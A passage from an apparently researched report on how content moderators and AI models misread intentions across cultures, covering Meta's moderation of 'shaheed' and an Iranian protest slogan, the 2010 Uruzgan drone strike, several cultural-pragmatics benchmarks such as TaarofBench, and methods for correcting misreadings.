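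The Board proposed that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list of attacks. Even then, the usual exceptions for reporting, discussion and condemnation should apply, since news reports about violence often show weapons.

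After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. The study found that only two supported Hamas. This is good evidence about the convention, but it doesn't measure how often Meta's rule was wrong. Nearly all the posts described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group, so the rule didn't cover them. The researchers also couldn't see posts that Meta had already removed.

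Some organisations warned the Board that a looser rule would make terrorism seem normal. The Board accepted that extremists use the word to glorify killers and that individual attackers have been drawn to martyrdom, but it found no research showing that the word itself leads to violence. It judged that the stricter rule's harm to ordinary speech outweighed the risk of loosening it. That judgement depends on values as well as meaning, so someone who fully agreed with the Board about what the word means could still prefer the stricter rule.

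Meta knew about the custom. It began to reconsider the rule in 2020, and acknowledged that it was removing posts that weren't meant as praise. But it couldn't agree on a replacement, and it worried that reviewers couldn't apply a subtler rule to so many posts. Meta accepted the Board's version after testing it on a sample of real posts, according to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, updated in July 2024.

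Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*, updated in August 2025, reports that after the change, the Board's data team found 19.5% more daily posts containing the word among those with over 50,000 views. We can't tell how many of the extra posts were harmless, and news events may explain some of the increase. Meta has declined to publish the accuracy of its classifiers by language, so outsiders can't calculate whether Arabic speakers still face a higher false alarm rate.

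### A slogan that sounds like a threat

The slogan "marg bar Khamenei" literally calls for the death of Ali Khamenei, who was Iran's Supreme Leader when protesters made it famous. They often used it to mean "down with Khamenei". In July 2022 someone posted it on Facebook with a cartoon attacking the compulsory hijab, and a moderator removed the post as a threat.

The moderator had followed instructions. The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) explains that Meta generally permitted "death to" statements because it considered them exaggeration. Meta made an exception for targets at high risk, including all heads of state, and told moderators to remove statements against them whatever the context. The company understood the figure of speech, but its rule did not let moderators allow for it where a mistake might lead to someone's death.

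Treating every "marg bar" as harmless would be just as wrong. The Board contrasts the slogan about Khamenei with "marg bar Salman Rushdie", which it considers different because of the religious ruling against the novelist and the attempts to kill him. The target changes what the speaker is likely to mean, even when the phrase and language are the same. A system that learned only that "marg bar" means "down with" in Persian would miss a real threat.

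The person who posted the cartoon could not create content for seven days or take part in groups for 30. Meta's automated system closed the appeal without a review. Meta restored the post only after the Board took up the case, and by then the national hijab day the post had anticipated was over. Yet Meta had temporarily allowed the slogan during three earlier periods of protest or election in Iran, so it already had good evidence of how people used the slogan.

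Meta accepted the Board's view of the slogan but noted in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader* that it has limited ability to know a speaker's intent. A follow-up in Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests*, updated in February 2025, reports about 30% more Instagram posts with the phrase after the decision. The increase was too large to attribute to chance, but the protests may have contributed to it. The Board found no significant change in Facebook groups and pages.

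### Newer AI and fewer reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use fewer outside moderators and rely more on AI, including tools built on large language models (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Language models can take a whole post into account, which should help with a word like "shaheed".

The early evidence is mixed. Meta says its new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people in its latest tests and found 10% more real violations. But Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

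Both accounts could be true, because an overall improvement can hide worse results for a small group. Suppose human moderators make 1,000 mistakes, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in the rest. If AI reduces the first number by 20% and increases the second by 50%, it makes 720 and 150 mistakes, for a total of 870, or 13% fewer. Meta would need to publish results by language to show that nothing like this has happened.

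Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, describes restrictions on an American protest coalition, a Senate candidate in Florida and the campaign of Brazil's president, Lula. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time, which shows that the systems failed but not that they misread a custom.

The cuts could also undo some of the progress with Arabic. Meta's system for matching posts to reviewers who know the dialect works only if there are enough of those reviewers. Employees told the Guardian that some teams have lost a third or half of their staff, though it is unclear whether the Arabic teams are among them.

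### The convoy in Uruzgan

Keeping people in charge doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. On 21 February 2010, an American helicopter strike hit three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. It killed up to 23 Afghan civilians and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan (2010). A crew in Nevada had been watching the vehicles through a Predator drone's cameras and had concluded that the people inside were insurgents on their way to attack.

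Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* recounts that the crew's sensor operator saw a cold spot on each passenger's chest in the infrared picture and found it strange. The pilot replied that people there had been wrapping things up in their "man dresses" so that the crew couldn't identify them. He meant the shalwar kameez, the loose shirt and trousers traditional in Afghanistan. The crew could see the clothing, but took ordinary dress as a way of hiding weapons.

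As a result, the absence of a visible weapon became suspicious in itself, which is an error in probability. If seeing a weapon would have made the crew more confident that the passengers were hostile, looking and not seeing one should have made them less confident. If the clothes could have hidden any weapon, the crew's confidence should have hardly changed, but it still should not have risen.

The misread clothing was one of several failures. The official investigation, led by Major General Timothy McHale, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force (*Probe rips drone crew in deaths*, The Spokesman-Review). It also criticised training, communication and decision-making.

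Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, suggests instead that those involved had already decided that a strike was desirable, and then identified weapons and "military aged males" in ways that would make it permissible under the rules. If so, the remark about clothing might have justified suspicion more than caused it. People also attribute outsiders' acts to bad character more readily than their own group's acts, so the crew might have reached the same conclusion however the passengers were dressed.

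Whatever caused the error, further human approval did not correct it. The helicopter strike went ahead based on the crew's account, so the crew's mistaken assumptions carried into the final decision.

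## Testing whether a model reads intentions correctly in an unfamiliar culture

Developers can look for a system's mistaken assumptions before deploying it by testing it on situations in which they already know what people mean. But a wrong answer can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model reads a Persian dialogue in which a guest refuses tea, and answers that she doesn't want any. The model may not know about ritual refusal, it may have misunderstood the Persian, or it may take every refusal literally, whatever the country. Or the question may be a bad one, and many people in Tehran would give the same answer.

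People who grew up with a cultural convention should write the test questions about it, since outsiders often know only the textbook version. Other insiders should then take the test. If they give the expected answer only 80% of the time, developers shouldn't expect a model to score 100%. Outsiders should take it too, because their scores show how much a person can work out by common sense alone.

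The test also needs matched questions in which only the convention changes. For example, the guest might refuse tea in the same words in a country with ritual refusal and in one without. A model with a fixed habit will get one of the two wrong, which a simple measure called Youden's index makes visible:

$$J = \text{share right where the convention applies} + \text{share right where it does not} - 1$$

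A model that interprets every refusal correctly scores 1, while one that takes every refusal literally or treats every refusal as politeness scores 0.

The developer can have the model translate the sentence or describe the picture before it interprets the person, to check that it recognised the words or objects. Recording which wrong answers the model picks also helps. The model is probably confused if they are scattered across all the options, but it has a bias if nearly all of them attribute hostility.

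Testers also need to be clear about which ability they are measuring. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowing about a culture, presenting that knowledge with care, and adapting as a conversation develops. They argue that people often treat a good score on one as evidence of general cultural ability. Reading intentions is a fourth ability, because a model could recite the rules of taarof and still take a guest's refusal literally.

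### Persian etiquette

TaarofBench, the Persian etiquette test by Gohari Sadr and colleagues, comes closest to meeting these requirements for a ritual convention. They wrote 100 role-play scenarios based on 15 academic and cultural sources and used GPT-4 to produce variations. Five native Persian speakers reviewed the resulting 450 scenarios. About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For instance, an employee should at first decline coffee from the boss, but a chief executive should accept a traditional drink that an employee has brought for everyone.

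The models wrote free-form replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the expectation. Its judgments matched human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50 replies. Three groups of 11 people also responded to 30 of the scenarios.

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | Youden's index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% | 0.73 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% | 0.47 |
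| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% | 0.24 |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% | between 0.10 and 0.35 |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. DeepSeek V3 had the best overall score, 56.2%, and the others scored between 52% and 55%. Dorna's extra training didn't help, since it scored slightly below Llama 3 when taarof was expected.

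All five models did much better when directness was appropriate, so most of their errors came from being too direct. The replies weren't rude by general standards. A politeness classifier approved 84.5% of Llama 3's replies, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. The models did best with gifts, perhaps because other cultures share this custom, so the training data contained more examples of it. They did worst with requests and compliments.

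When Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian, every model improved where taarof was expected. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. Llama 3 and Dorna gained 12.8 and 11.0 points. The larger models had evidently learned more about taarof than their English replies showed.

The models failed at what *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) calls "cultural scoping", which means working out which culture's expectations apply. The paper lists both place names and the language of a request among the clues. The English scenarios said that the scene was in Iran, but removing those words made little difference to the three larger models, which responded to the language and made little use of the country. Someone who asks such a model in English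 how to treat an Iranian host would get worse advice than someone who asks in Persian.

TaarofBench measures manners better than it measures whether a model reads intentions correctly. In 44% of cases, the model has to start the taarof ritual itself, so a model that fails to do so hasn't misread anyone's intentions. In the other cases, it has to respond to someone else's offer or polite formula, but it could understand the formula perfectly and still reply too bluntly.

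A model can also give the right reply for the wrong reason. GPT-4o sometimes insisted on paying a restaurant bill and gave the reason that men customarily pay for women. In 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender, it gave the expected reply 43.6% of the time to women and 30.9% of the time to men, although the etiquette was the same. These pairs vary the person but not the convention. To test whether a model reads intentions correctly, a developer would do better to vary the convention by asking whether a taxi driver who offers a free ride wants his fare, once for a ride in Tehran and once for a ride in a city where drivers mean such offers.

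### Soft refusals in Indian languages

A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with "let's see, I'll try" is politely declining, but models predicted that she meant to come. When a young Malayalam speaker at a wedding accepted a cash gift while saying that it wasn't necessary, models took this as a genuine refusal. The models made opposite errors about what the two people wanted, both because they took the words literally.

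These examples come from Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, a test of implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote all 578 items, one writer for each language, and the team removed items that a model could answer from surface clues. Some items are multiple-choice questions with four options. Others give a statement about the scene, and the model has to decide whether the scene supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged across the four languages and five types of meaning, the results were:

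| Model | Multiple choice | Supports, contradicts or neither |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 43% |
| Sarvam 105B | 77% | 43% |
| Command A 111B | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67% | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 35% |

Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions and 33% on the others, so even the model that did best on multiple choice did poorly without a list of interpretations to pick from. Sarvam's developers trained it specially on Indian languages, but it did worse on multiple choice than the much smaller Gemma. On the multiple-choice questions about requests, offers and refusals, the five models scored 90–100% in Hindi but 33–89% in Tamil. Each of those scores seems to rest on only about ten questions, so a gap of 10 or 20 points between two models means little.

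Singh and colleagues recorded what kinds of errors the models made. Some wrong options gave the literal meaning, and these made up 59.1% of the models' wrong answers, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing. When a statement contradicted what the speaker meant, the models labeled it as supported by the scene 53.8% of the time and answered correctly only 23.1% of the time.

Literal readings can make people seem kinder than they are. When an aunt greeted a latecomer in Punjabi with "the VIP has arrived", all five models took her sarcasm for a warm welcome. All five also made the opposite error when an elder told a younger relative that he looked thin. They took this conventional way of showing care as mockery.

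Some of these failures probably came from trouble reading the words. The test used the Latin alphabet, as many Indians do when typing. When the models read the same questions in native scripts, their multiple-choice accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.5%. The main results also include no scores from people inside or outside the culture, and no matched questions from another culture. We therefore can't tell from this test alone whether models interpret remarks literally because Indian conventions are unfamiliar to them or because they do so in every culture.

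### Comparing English and Chinese on newer models

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 943 questions in English and 943 in Mandarin Chinese about indirect requests, irony, deception and other kinds of implied meaning. Most of the Chinese questions are adapted from the English ones, with new names, idioms and places. The remaining questions in both languages come from television comedies, one American and one Chinese. Ten native speakers of each language also answered the comedy questions. The models' mistakes in interpreting conversation were more often literal readings than the speakers' mistakes were. Half of the comedy questions are in English, so unfamiliar customs probably don't fully explain the literal readings.

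The test also covers more recent models. On indirect requests, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 97% in English and 100% in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 93% and 98%. Llama 3.2 3B, a small and older model, scored 88% in English but only 37% in Chinese. Stronger models have therefore closed the gap on these questions, at least between two languages with abundant training text.

This doesn't mean they would now do well on taarof. When Cao and colleagues adapted a question, they kept the speaker's purpose and changed the details so that Chinese readers would recognise it, so a convention with no English counterpart would never enter such a test. Nobody seems to have published TaarofBench results for models from late 2026, and all the models in the original study have successors.

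*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a Japanese test, still in development, that may help. It includes tasks in which a model must complete a refusal while avoiding replies that are grammatical but too direct. The first version has 56 questions on each feature, and the developers plan to add matched English questions and independent checks by native speakers.

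### Choosing the kinder answer

Models have scored much higher on tests with pictures, for a worrying reason. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) introduced CulturalToM-VQA, a test of 5,095 multiple-choice questions based on 394 photographs of rituals, celebrations and other social scenes. The questions ask what the people in the photographs felt, believed or intended. GPT-4.1 wrote them, and annotators who had taken a 40-hour course on the cultures shown helped filter them. Three human raters answered a sample of 481 questions, and their majority answer was right 98% of the time.

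The best of the ten models, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 94% overall. The newer models scored 97–100% on the simplest questions, which were about feelings and other mental states that a viewer could infer from visible behaviour. They did worse on questions about false beliefs, where someone in the scene is wrong about what is happening. Accuracy on these questions ranged from 19% to 83% across the ten models. This weakness also matters for reading customs, as with the taxi driver whose foreign passenger doesn't insist on paying.

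Al Nazi and colleagues then removed the pictures. Qwen2.5-VL still answered 90–95% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points in any part of the test. One question asked what feeling a group of children shared, and offered disappointment, nervousness, confusion or happiness. A person can't answer that without seeing the children, but all three models tested without pictures correctly chose happiness.

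The researchers suspect that models pick the most positive option. The annotators had removed content that showed people in an undignified light, so the right answers tended to be positive, and developers had trained the models to be helpful and harmless. If the most positive option were right in 90% of questions, a model that always chose it would score 90% without understanding anyone. It would also miss every quarrel and threat, which is the opposite mistake from seeing hostility in ordinary behaviour. To find out whether models do this, a tester would need scenes in which the correct answer is negative.

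Recent models also rate motives more favorably than people do when a story has no pictures. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models from 2026, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated his concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did on a six-point scale. They also rated his intent to harm the colleague 0.08 to 1.71 points lower than people did.

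Wu and Shi gave Gemma 4 12B a similar story and had it explain a whistleblower's motives in its own words. At most 1% of its answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, compared with 8.5–16.3% of people's answers. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the whistleblower a grudge, 55–93% of Gemma's answers mentioned such a motive. The model could therefore offer malice as an explanation, but gave it a low prior probability.

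Wu and Shi found little sign that Gemma suspected malice without saying so. They trained simple classifiers to detect motives in its internal activity, and little malice showed up there either. But Gemma's ratings weren't always generous, since it rated a doctor who kept quiet lower than people did even on good motives. The doctor is also fictional, so people may have been too cynical about him rather than the models too generous. And because the experiment didn't vary culture, it doesn't show whether models are equally generous to people with unfamiliar customs.

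### The same gesture in different countries

Crossed fingers mean good luck in the United States but can offend people in Vietnam, especially women. Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gesture*, used such differences to build matched questions about the same gesture in different countries. They collected 288 gesture-country pairs, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. For each pair, about five people from the surrounding region, though not always from the country itself, judged how offensive the gesture was in that country.

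Most language models labeled too many gestures offensive. When given pictures, GPT-4o correctly labeled 87% of the offensive gestures but only 42% of the harmless ones, for a Youden's index of 0.29. Gemma 2B flagged 99% of both kinds, so its index was 0. The image generator DALL-E 3 had the opposite problem, refusing only 10.7% of requests to draw an offensive gesture. It accepted at least 93% of the harmless requests, and its index was no higher than about 0.10.

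On the matched questions, the country sometimes made little difference to the model's answers. Some gestures are harmless in the United States and offensive elsewhere. GPT-4o correctly called these offensive 87% of the time when asked about the other country, but it also wrongly called them offensive 70% of the time when asked about the United States.

But GPT-4o made the opposite mistake when the researchers showed it a gesture with a friendly American meaning and asked whether they could use it for that purpose in a country where it was offensive. It wrongly approved 82.8% of the time. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that models fall back on American meanings. That fits this result better than the earlier one, in which GPT-4o often called gestures offensive even in the United States. The model may instead go along with whatever meaning the question suggests, such as offence or good luck.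 A more neutral question, such as what the person in the picture means, would help to separate the two explanations.

The researchers counted a gesture as offensive if at least three annotators found it rude or worse, or if at least one found it hateful. A stricter definition would leave more harmless gestures for the models to flag wrongly, so the broad definition doesn't explain the false alarms.

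Offence is also different from intention. An American tourist who crosses her fingers in Hanoi may upset someone, but she means to wish them luck. A system must know the local convention to warn her, but it can judge her fairly only if it knows that she may not share that convention. This test covers only knowledge of the local convention.

### Explaining success and failure

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, took the reverse approach by holding the event constant and changing the person. They put names associated with different genders, races, religions and nationalities into 400 templates about events such as winning a mathematics competition or failing a class, which produced about 140,000 prompts. The model chose among effort, ability, the difficulty of the task and luck as the explanation. The researchers then calculated

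$$d = (p_{\text{effort}} + p_{\text{ability}}) - (p_{\text{difficulty}} + p_{\text{luck}})$$

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to that explanation. A positive *d* means that the model favoured dispositional explanations, and a negative *d* means that it favoured situational ones.

The explanations changed with the name, but in no single direction. Aya Expanse 8B leaned towards difficulty and luck, while Qwen 32B and Llama 3.3 70B leaned towards effort. Raj and colleagues conclude that the models favour dominant groups, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion. The models often blamed French, German and Japanese people's failures on their own lack of effort or ability. All three models also put more of the blame on a person's own shortcomings when a second person failed at the same task.

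The study shows that a person's identity can change a model's explanation of the same event, as it changed people's explanations in the experiments on Hindus and Muslims in India. It can't show which explanations are mistaken because, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can say whether a fictional student failed through laziness or because the test was hard. Few people fail on purpose, so the study also provides little evidence about how models read intentions.

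### Whether the errors are systematic

None of the tests meets every requirement.

| Test | Insiders' part | Human scores | Only the convention changes | Check on recognition | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taarof, Gohari Sadr and colleagues | Reviewed the scenarios | Insiders and outsiders | Partly, since settings change too | Partly, through Persian versions | Too direct |
| Indian languages, Singh and colleagues | Wrote the questions | None in the main results | No | Partly, through native scripts | Too literal |
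| English and Chinese, Cao and colleagues | Answered the comedy questions | Insiders only | No, the purpose stays the same | No | Too literal |
| Photographs, Al Nazi and colleagues | Not specified | One group, 98% | No | No, but they removed the pictures | Perhaps too kind |
| Gestures, Yerukola and colleagues | Supplied the answers | None on the models' task | Yes | Partly, through names and descriptions | Depends on the question |
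| Success and failure, Raj and colleagues | None | None | No, only the person changes | No | Unknown, as there are no right answers |

There is good evidence that the models tested on Persian etiquette were too direct, and those tested on Indian languages too literal, far more often than random mistakes would explain. The evidence doesn't show whether models in general overestimate or underestimate hostility. They flagged harmless gestures and mistook an elder's concern for mockery, but they also welcomed an aunt's sarcasm and played down a whistleblower's possible malice. The developer of a threat detector therefore has to measure whether that particular system overestimates or underestimates hostility on the particular question it will answer.

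Models also tend to fail on the same questions. On the harder format in the Indian test, Singh and colleagues report that four models all failed the same 24.7% of the items. If each had failed independently at its average rate, they would all have failed only about 11%. The overlap may reflect shared assumptions, although some of it must arise because some questions are harder. Either way, taking a vote among several models would leave many of the errors in place.

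Only TaarofBench allows a comparison between models and people from outside the culture, and the two are similar in their reasoning as well as their scores. Some non-Iranians, like the models, reasoned that men should pay or carry the heavy bag. One participant immediately accepted a friend's proposal to meet at the friend's home instead, to avoid seeming rude, although Persian manners called for him to persist with his own invitation.

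Similar scores don't prove that people and models make the same mistakes. If each fails about 58% of the scenarios that call for taarof, they will both fail about a third of them by chance. To find out whether their mistakes match, a researcher would have to test many more than 11 outsiders and compare their answers with the models' on each scenario.

Models and cultural outsiders may also misread intentions for different reasons. A non-Iranian who has never heard of taarof can't do better by hearing the question in Persian. But DeepSeek V3 scored 68.6% in Persian, above the 60.0% that heritage speakers scored on the English scenarios, so it has at least some of the knowledge and often fails to apply it in English. Developers should therefore test a system in every language its users will speak to it, including languages that the people it has to understand wouldn't use among themselves.

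## Correcting misreadings

Once a test reveals a misreading, a designer can change the reward function, the behaviour model, the training examples or what the system does when it is unsure.

| Remedy | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learn a separate reward function for each group | Behaviour from each group, and a group label for each person | It reports a difference in conventions as a difference in wishes |
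| Learn the behaviour model from data | Cases in which someone knows the person's true wish | It goes wrong when people behave differently from the training cases |
| Train on insiders' examples | Scenes with replies that insiders approve | It teaches one convention, which the system may then use in the wrong place |
| Ask, or hold back | Someone who will answer frankly, or a reviewer who knows the custom | An overconfident system never asks, and a cautious one asks too often |

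### A separate reward function for each group

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, had 190 White and 110 Latino residents of the United States play an online cooking game. Each player had 60 seconds to make onion soups in one half of a kitchen. The player's onions were close to the stove, but the chef in the other half had to walk much further for theirs. Whenever that chef walked empty-handed past the counter between the two halves, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help. The player could help by leaving an onion on the counter, but this took time away from their own soups. The players didn't know that the other chef was a computer program.

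In the first round, Latino players gave away 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players gave away 0.14. The researchers then used IRL to infer a reward function for each group from 2,958 recordings of players carrying an onion to their own pot or to the shared counter. With the value of having onions in one's own pot set to 1, the inferred value of the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for Latino players and 0.08 for White players.

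A program that acted on the Latino reward function tended to share more than its White counterpart in six kitchens with new layouts. It also gave away more money in a donation game, after the researchers specified by hand that money corresponded to onions in the kitchen game. But a mistaken reward function could transfer just as well. No people played the donation game, so we don't know whether Latino and White players would have differed there. Oliveira and colleagues mention a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

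The bigger problem is that the method uses one behaviour model for both groups. Suppose that players who take the exclamation mark as a plea give away 0.30 onions per soup, and players who ignore or don't understand it give away 0.05. If 76% of Latino players and 36% of White players took it as a plea, the averages would be exactly 0.24 and 0.14, even if both groups cared equally about the other chef. The system would still have to infer that Latino players were more altruistic, because the features it used to describe the game don't include the call for help.

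Players may also have had different expectations of their partner. In a second round they swapped sides, and the program helped half of them. Those players gave away significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. Sharing therefore depends partly on how the partner has behaved, which the reward functions leave out. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what players believed about the other chef or intended towards it. They could have asked each player what the mark meant, or explained it to everyone beforehand and seen whether the gap shrank.

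The groups also differed in gender, with men making up 48% of the Latino players and 22% of the White players. The gap in sharing between men and women was about twice as large as the gap between the two groups, so gender could explain a third or more of the raw difference. The groups still differed significantly after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and politics, but they inferred the reward functions from unadjusted play. The "Latino" program may therefore have learned partly how men play.

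A group's reward function is also a poor guide to any one member's behavior. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen Latino player would have shared more than a randomly chosen White player about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

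A designer can avoid group labels by learning each person's priorities separately. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write a person's reward function as a weighted sum:

$$R_i = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, r_k$$

Here each *r* measures how well an action serves one value, such as safety or speed, and the weights *w* show how much person *i* cares about each value. Two neighbours can then have different weights, whatever their ethnicity. The researchers tested this method only in simulations of firefighting and choosing a route. The method also leaves the main problem unsolved, because a system that doesn't know about ritual refusal would still conclude that a guest who politely refuses tea cares little about it.

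### Learning the behaviour model from data

A system could instead learn how people in each group turn wishes into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal this, so Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on examples that included each person's rewards as well as their behaviour. The examples came from 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids, including some who were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a small reward on the way to a larger one. After training on 7,000 examples, the network inferred the rewards in 1,000 new cases.

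Acting on the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum on average. The same kind of network earned 79.7% when the researchers trained it to assume Boltzmann rationality and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect choices. They trained another version without anyone's true rewards, starting from the assumption that people choose almost perfectly and then adjusting the network to fit their behaviour. This version earned about 85%, but close to nothing without the starting assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

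Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the network planned imprecisely. When the simulated people chose perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1% and the network 86.9%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. That seems too pessimistic, since the exact calculation earned only 8.7% when otherwise rational people chose with Boltzmann noise. Exact planning helps only if the designer has the right model of behaviour, which a designer facing an unfamiliar convention lacks.

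*Supervised Reward Inference* removes the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. On the grids designed by Shah and colleagues, this method came close to the maximum for every kind of simulated person. It also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, even though the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

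The method worked better on systematic errors than on random ones. If a demonstrator always reaches for the point opposite the goal, the network can learn to reverse the error. This is encouraging because conventions are systematic too. But the network can infer a wish only if different wishes lead to different behaviour. In the tea example, guests refuse a first offer about equally often whether or not they want tea, so even perfect training would leave the system 49% sure that a guest who refused once wants tea. The designer would have to train it on the whole exchange, up to the third offer.

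The researchers knew the true rewards because they had chosen them, but a designer who studies real people has to find out what they want. In the arrowhead experiment, the experimenters knew this because they told players which interaction to act out. For tea, a designer could watch what guests pour for themselves when the host is out of the room, then see how the same guests respond to an offer. But guests who know they are in an experiment may drop the ritual, and the method can need a lot of data. On the pick-and-place task with misleading demonstrations, the robot using the inferred rewards got 78% of the way to the goal when the training data covered 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled situations each, and 2% of the way when it covered 80 tasks with 100 situations each.

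The method's guarantee also requires people to behave as they did in the training data. A robot trained on guests who follow ritual refusal would misread guests who mean what they say. After one refusal, it would put the probability that such a guest wants tea at 49%, when the correct figure is 10%.

### Training on insiders' examples

Insiders can say what a good reply would be even when nobody can record what people privately want. Gohari Sadr and colleagues used such judgements to teach taarof to Llama 3 8B. They set aside 105 of their 450 scenarios for testing and built training examples from the rest. Without any retraining, adding 12 worked examples to the prompt raised the model's score on scenarios that call for taarof from 37.2% to 57.6%. This suggests that the model had already learned more about the convention than its default replies showed.

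They also retrained the model in two ways. Fine-tuning taught it to imitate good replies. Direct preference optimisation gave it a good and a bad reply to the same scenario and made the good one more likely relative to the bad one. The table adds Youden's index, calculated from the published scores, to show how well the model tells the two kinds of scenario apart:

| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | Youden's index |
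|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 0.37 |
| Preference optimisation | 79.5% | 70.4% | 0.50 |
| Native speakers (on 30 scenarios) | 81.8% | 90.9% | 0.73 |

After preference optimisation, the model was almost as good as native speakers at using taarof where Persian manners call for it. It was still much worse at recognising when to be direct, though that score is based on only 27 scenarios.

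GPT-4 helped write the training replies and also judged the results, so the retrained model may have learned GPT-4's version of taarof along with the Iranian one. In one scenario, a friend offers to pay for popcorn at a cinema. The retrained model politely objected and added, "You're a guest in our home". GPT-4 accepted this reply, although it suggests that the model had learned a polite formula without taking the setting into account.

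Gohari Sadr and colleagues didn't test whether learning taarof helps a model with other conventions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer in *NORMCRAFT*. They trained a model on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For each of 340 norms, the training data included one scene in which someone was about to act, one in which they followed the norm and one in which they broke it. For each of the other 270, it included a scene in which someone broke the norm and an explanation of the conflict. The model learned to generate a statement of the norm, which a second model used to write a reply.

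On a test of questions from various cultures, 52.4% of the second model's replies reflected a relevant norm when it worked alone. Fine-tuning it directly on good replies raised this to 58.8%, and giving it the trained model's norms raised it to 76.8%. This suggests that training on many conventions can help with questions outside the training set. However, when two people checked the replies to 50 of the questions, they found a relevant norm in 73% of the replies that used the trained model and in 75% of those that used an untrained one with three examples in its prompt. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making a model state the norm before it replies.

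Fine-tuning on replies also lowered the second model's accuracy on a multiple-choice social studies test from 94.0% to 83.5%, perhaps because it had practised only open-ended answers. A designer who corrects one kind of misreading this way should therefore repeat the older tests.

### Training people to explain acts as insiders do

Psychologists tried a similar remedy on people decades earlier. In 1971 Fred Fiedler, Terence Mitchell and Harry Triandis described the culture assimilator, a self-teaching course for people about to work in another culture. The trainee reads a short story about a misunderstanding between a visitor and a local person, then chooses among explanations of what the local person did. The trainee then learns which explanation local people favour and why the others are wrong. Triandis called the aim "isomorphic attributions", which means explaining an act the way the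 person who did it would.

Evaluations have found fairly consistently that trainees get better at choosing insiders' explanations. There is less evidence that they then behave more effectively or get on better with local people. Similarly, the TaarofBench results show that a model can write the replies insiders expect, but not that it understands what the other person wants.

The assimilator has one advantage over pairs of good and bad replies because it teaches the reason for an act. A trainee who knows that a guest refuses tea to avoid seeming greedy can guess how the guest will respond to a gift. A designer could use it to prepare people who label training data, then check whether their labels move closer to the actors' own accounts of their intentions. If the labels only move closer to the course's answers, the labellers may have replaced one set of habits with another.

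### Asking, or holding back

If a system can't tell what someone means, it can ask. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) built an assistant that helps users answer messages. It sorts the relevant facts into observed, inferred and unknown. It asks the user at most one question, and only if the answer could change the reply.

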